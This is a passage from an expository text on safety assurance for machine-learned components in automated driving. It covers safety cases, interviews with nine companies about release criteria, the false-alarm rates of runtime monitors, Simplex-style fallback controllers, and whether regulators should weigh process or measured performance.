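Borg and colleagues wrote a complete safety case for SMIRK's detector, following AMLAS, a guide from the University of York. The wording of the claims strongly affected which weaknesses the case revealed. SMIRK could meet its limit for missed pedestrians despite rejecting the construction worker, because the claim covered all pedestrians together. A separate claim for each kind of pedestrian would have made the weakness hard to overlook.

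One objection to safety cases is that their writers want the system to pass and may collect only evidence in its favour. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a newer method, Assurance 2.0, to cars. The method tries to counter this bias by requiring writers to look for reasons why each claim could be false, as in the table's last column, but this helps only with reasons that somebody thinks of.

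A safety case can also show that a standard does not adequately address a problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) presents an argument about delayed steering in a car that uses a large language model, and concludes that the measures in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are not yet sufficient for such models.

### How nine companies decide

To find out how companies make the decision in practice, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. None of the nine used a single threshold. They combined several criteria:

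- One expert compared the results with requirements written before the test campaign began.
- Two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether they needed more tests.
- Two relied partly on engineering experience when the numbers did not give a clear answer.
- Two said that time and resources also limited how much they tested.

Some companies also look for saturation, meaning that the car keeps behaving as expected as its mileage grows. One expert described a release in stages, each with a target mileage. Another found it hard to say how many miles are enough. Saturation is weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, a million miles without a failure are still compatible with one failure every 330,000 miles.

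The expert who found mileage hard to judge also used goal structuring notation. It helped to organise the argument, but not to decide what "safe enough" means in the top-level claim, which can involve ethics and law as well as engineering. Song and colleagues found that companies had practical ways to collect more scenarios, make simulations more realistic and retrieve data from vehicles. Nobody reported a generally effective method for setting acceptance criteria or for arguing that a learned system is safe, so more tests alone would not solve the companies' main problem.

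The researchers interviewed only nine experts and drew seven of them from their own contacts. None of the experts was based in the United States, and the researchers did not inspect any company's tests. The interviews show which criteria some companies use, but not how common each criterion is or whether using it leads to better decisions.

### Monitors in service

Programmers have long added checks that run while the software is in use, such as assertions, which are lines of code that test a condition and raise an alarm if it is false. The time-to-collision code could assert that the closing speed is above zero before dividing by it. The counterpart for a trained component is a runtime monitor. SMIRK has two. The anomaly detector checks the input, and the rule that a pedestrian can't be in the air checks the output.

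*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes monitors based on formal specifications and argues that they can serve as safety mechanisms under ISO 26262. The system logs each violation so that engineers can improve the model or the specification. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* devotes a part to reducing the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour.

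Assertions rarely raise false alarms, because a closing speed either is above zero or isn't. A monitor for a trained component usually has to guess, and when failures are rare, most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose the detector fails in one image out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of the images that the detector gets right. Among 10,000 images, it raises on average 0.99 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

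$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. At 10 images a second, 10,000 images take 17 minutes, so the monitor would raise an alarm about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be correct, it could raise a false alarm on only one image in 10,000.

Whether this matters depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A car that braked fully each time would endanger everyone behind it. If the car only saves the image, the same monitor is very useful, because engineers can review 101 images instead of 10,000 and will almost certainly find the failure.

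Developers can reduce false alarms by acting only after several alarms in a row, but the benefit is limited because a monitor's errors on neighbouring images are also correlated. The 99% figure is also uncertain, since developers can only measure it on failures they already have. A monitor trained on the same data as the detector may miss the same unfamiliar situations.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

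A monitor makes the system safer only if its alarm triggers a useful response. In the Simplex architecture, a trained component normally controls the system, and a monitor hands control when necessary to a simpler controller that engineers have verified by conventional means. Zheng and colleagues base their research agenda for systems with large AI models on this design. Testing would supply the thresholds at which the monitor switches controllers.

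The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a trained planner drives a car, and the fallback is full braking. If the monitor checks the situation every $\Delta t$ seconds, it can leave the planner in control only if the car could still stop after the next interval. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and a car that does not speed up, this means

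$$d \geq v\,\Delta t + v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With the earlier braking figures and a check every 0.1 s, the limit at 50 km/h is about 20.4 m. Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision without knowing how the planner works, so they no longer need to show that the planner almost never makes a dangerous decision.

The proof assumes that $d$ is correct. If $d$ comes from the camera detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no obstacle to react to and never switches. The Simplex design therefore protects better against bad decisions than against bad perception. An independent radar could supply the distance instead. But if the radar can't tell a pedestrian from a harmless metal object, it would cause more ghost braking, which cameras are added partly to reduce.

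Stopping is also not always safe, for example on a railway crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Some companies use people as the fallback instead, but people also make mistakes, as the remote assistant did when misjudging the school bus in Austin. Testers therefore have to test both the fallback and the handover to it.

Aviation regulators have so far been reluctant to accept a reliable fallback as a reason to test the trained component less rigorously. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a trained component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not do so for Collins either.

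### Process or measured performance

Regulators and engineers disagree about which evidence should count most. Process evidence shows that developers worked carefully, for example that they wrote requirements for the data and had someone else check the data. Performance evidence shows how well the finished system does in tests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on process and too little on evaluating the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence in that estimate and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

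The committee behind ED-324 calls its approach performance-based, and its draft requires tests of the trained model. EASA's process also includes tests of the converted model in step 7. Both sides therefore want both kinds of evidence, and they disagree mainly about which kind the release decision should be based on when the two conflict or one is weak.

The best argument for relying on process is that tests can't measure very low failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours. DO-178C relies on careful development for the same reason. But for hand-written code, decades of service support the assumption that such care produces reliable software. Trained components have no such record, and nobody has yet shown that teams that follow the W-shaped process have fewer dangerous failures. A team could complete all nine steps even if its data contained no construction workers.

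Measured performance is more direct evidence than records of the development process, but a score means little without some of those records. If test images leaked into the training data, or if engineers tested the model before converting it for deployment, an excellent score may not apply to the product. Someone has to check where the data came from and which version of the model the engineers tested.

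A reasonable rule is to block release if the deployed detector misses too many pedestrians, whatever the process evidence shows. If it passes, process evidence helps to show whether the result can be trusted. Neither measured performance nor process evidence is enough for failures too rare to measure, which is a good reason for ED-324 to stop at level C. Collins avoided this problem by choosing a less critical function, but the developers of a pedestrian brake can't, because its errors can kill. They would need a narrow ODD and, where possible, a verified safeguard that does not depend on the camera.
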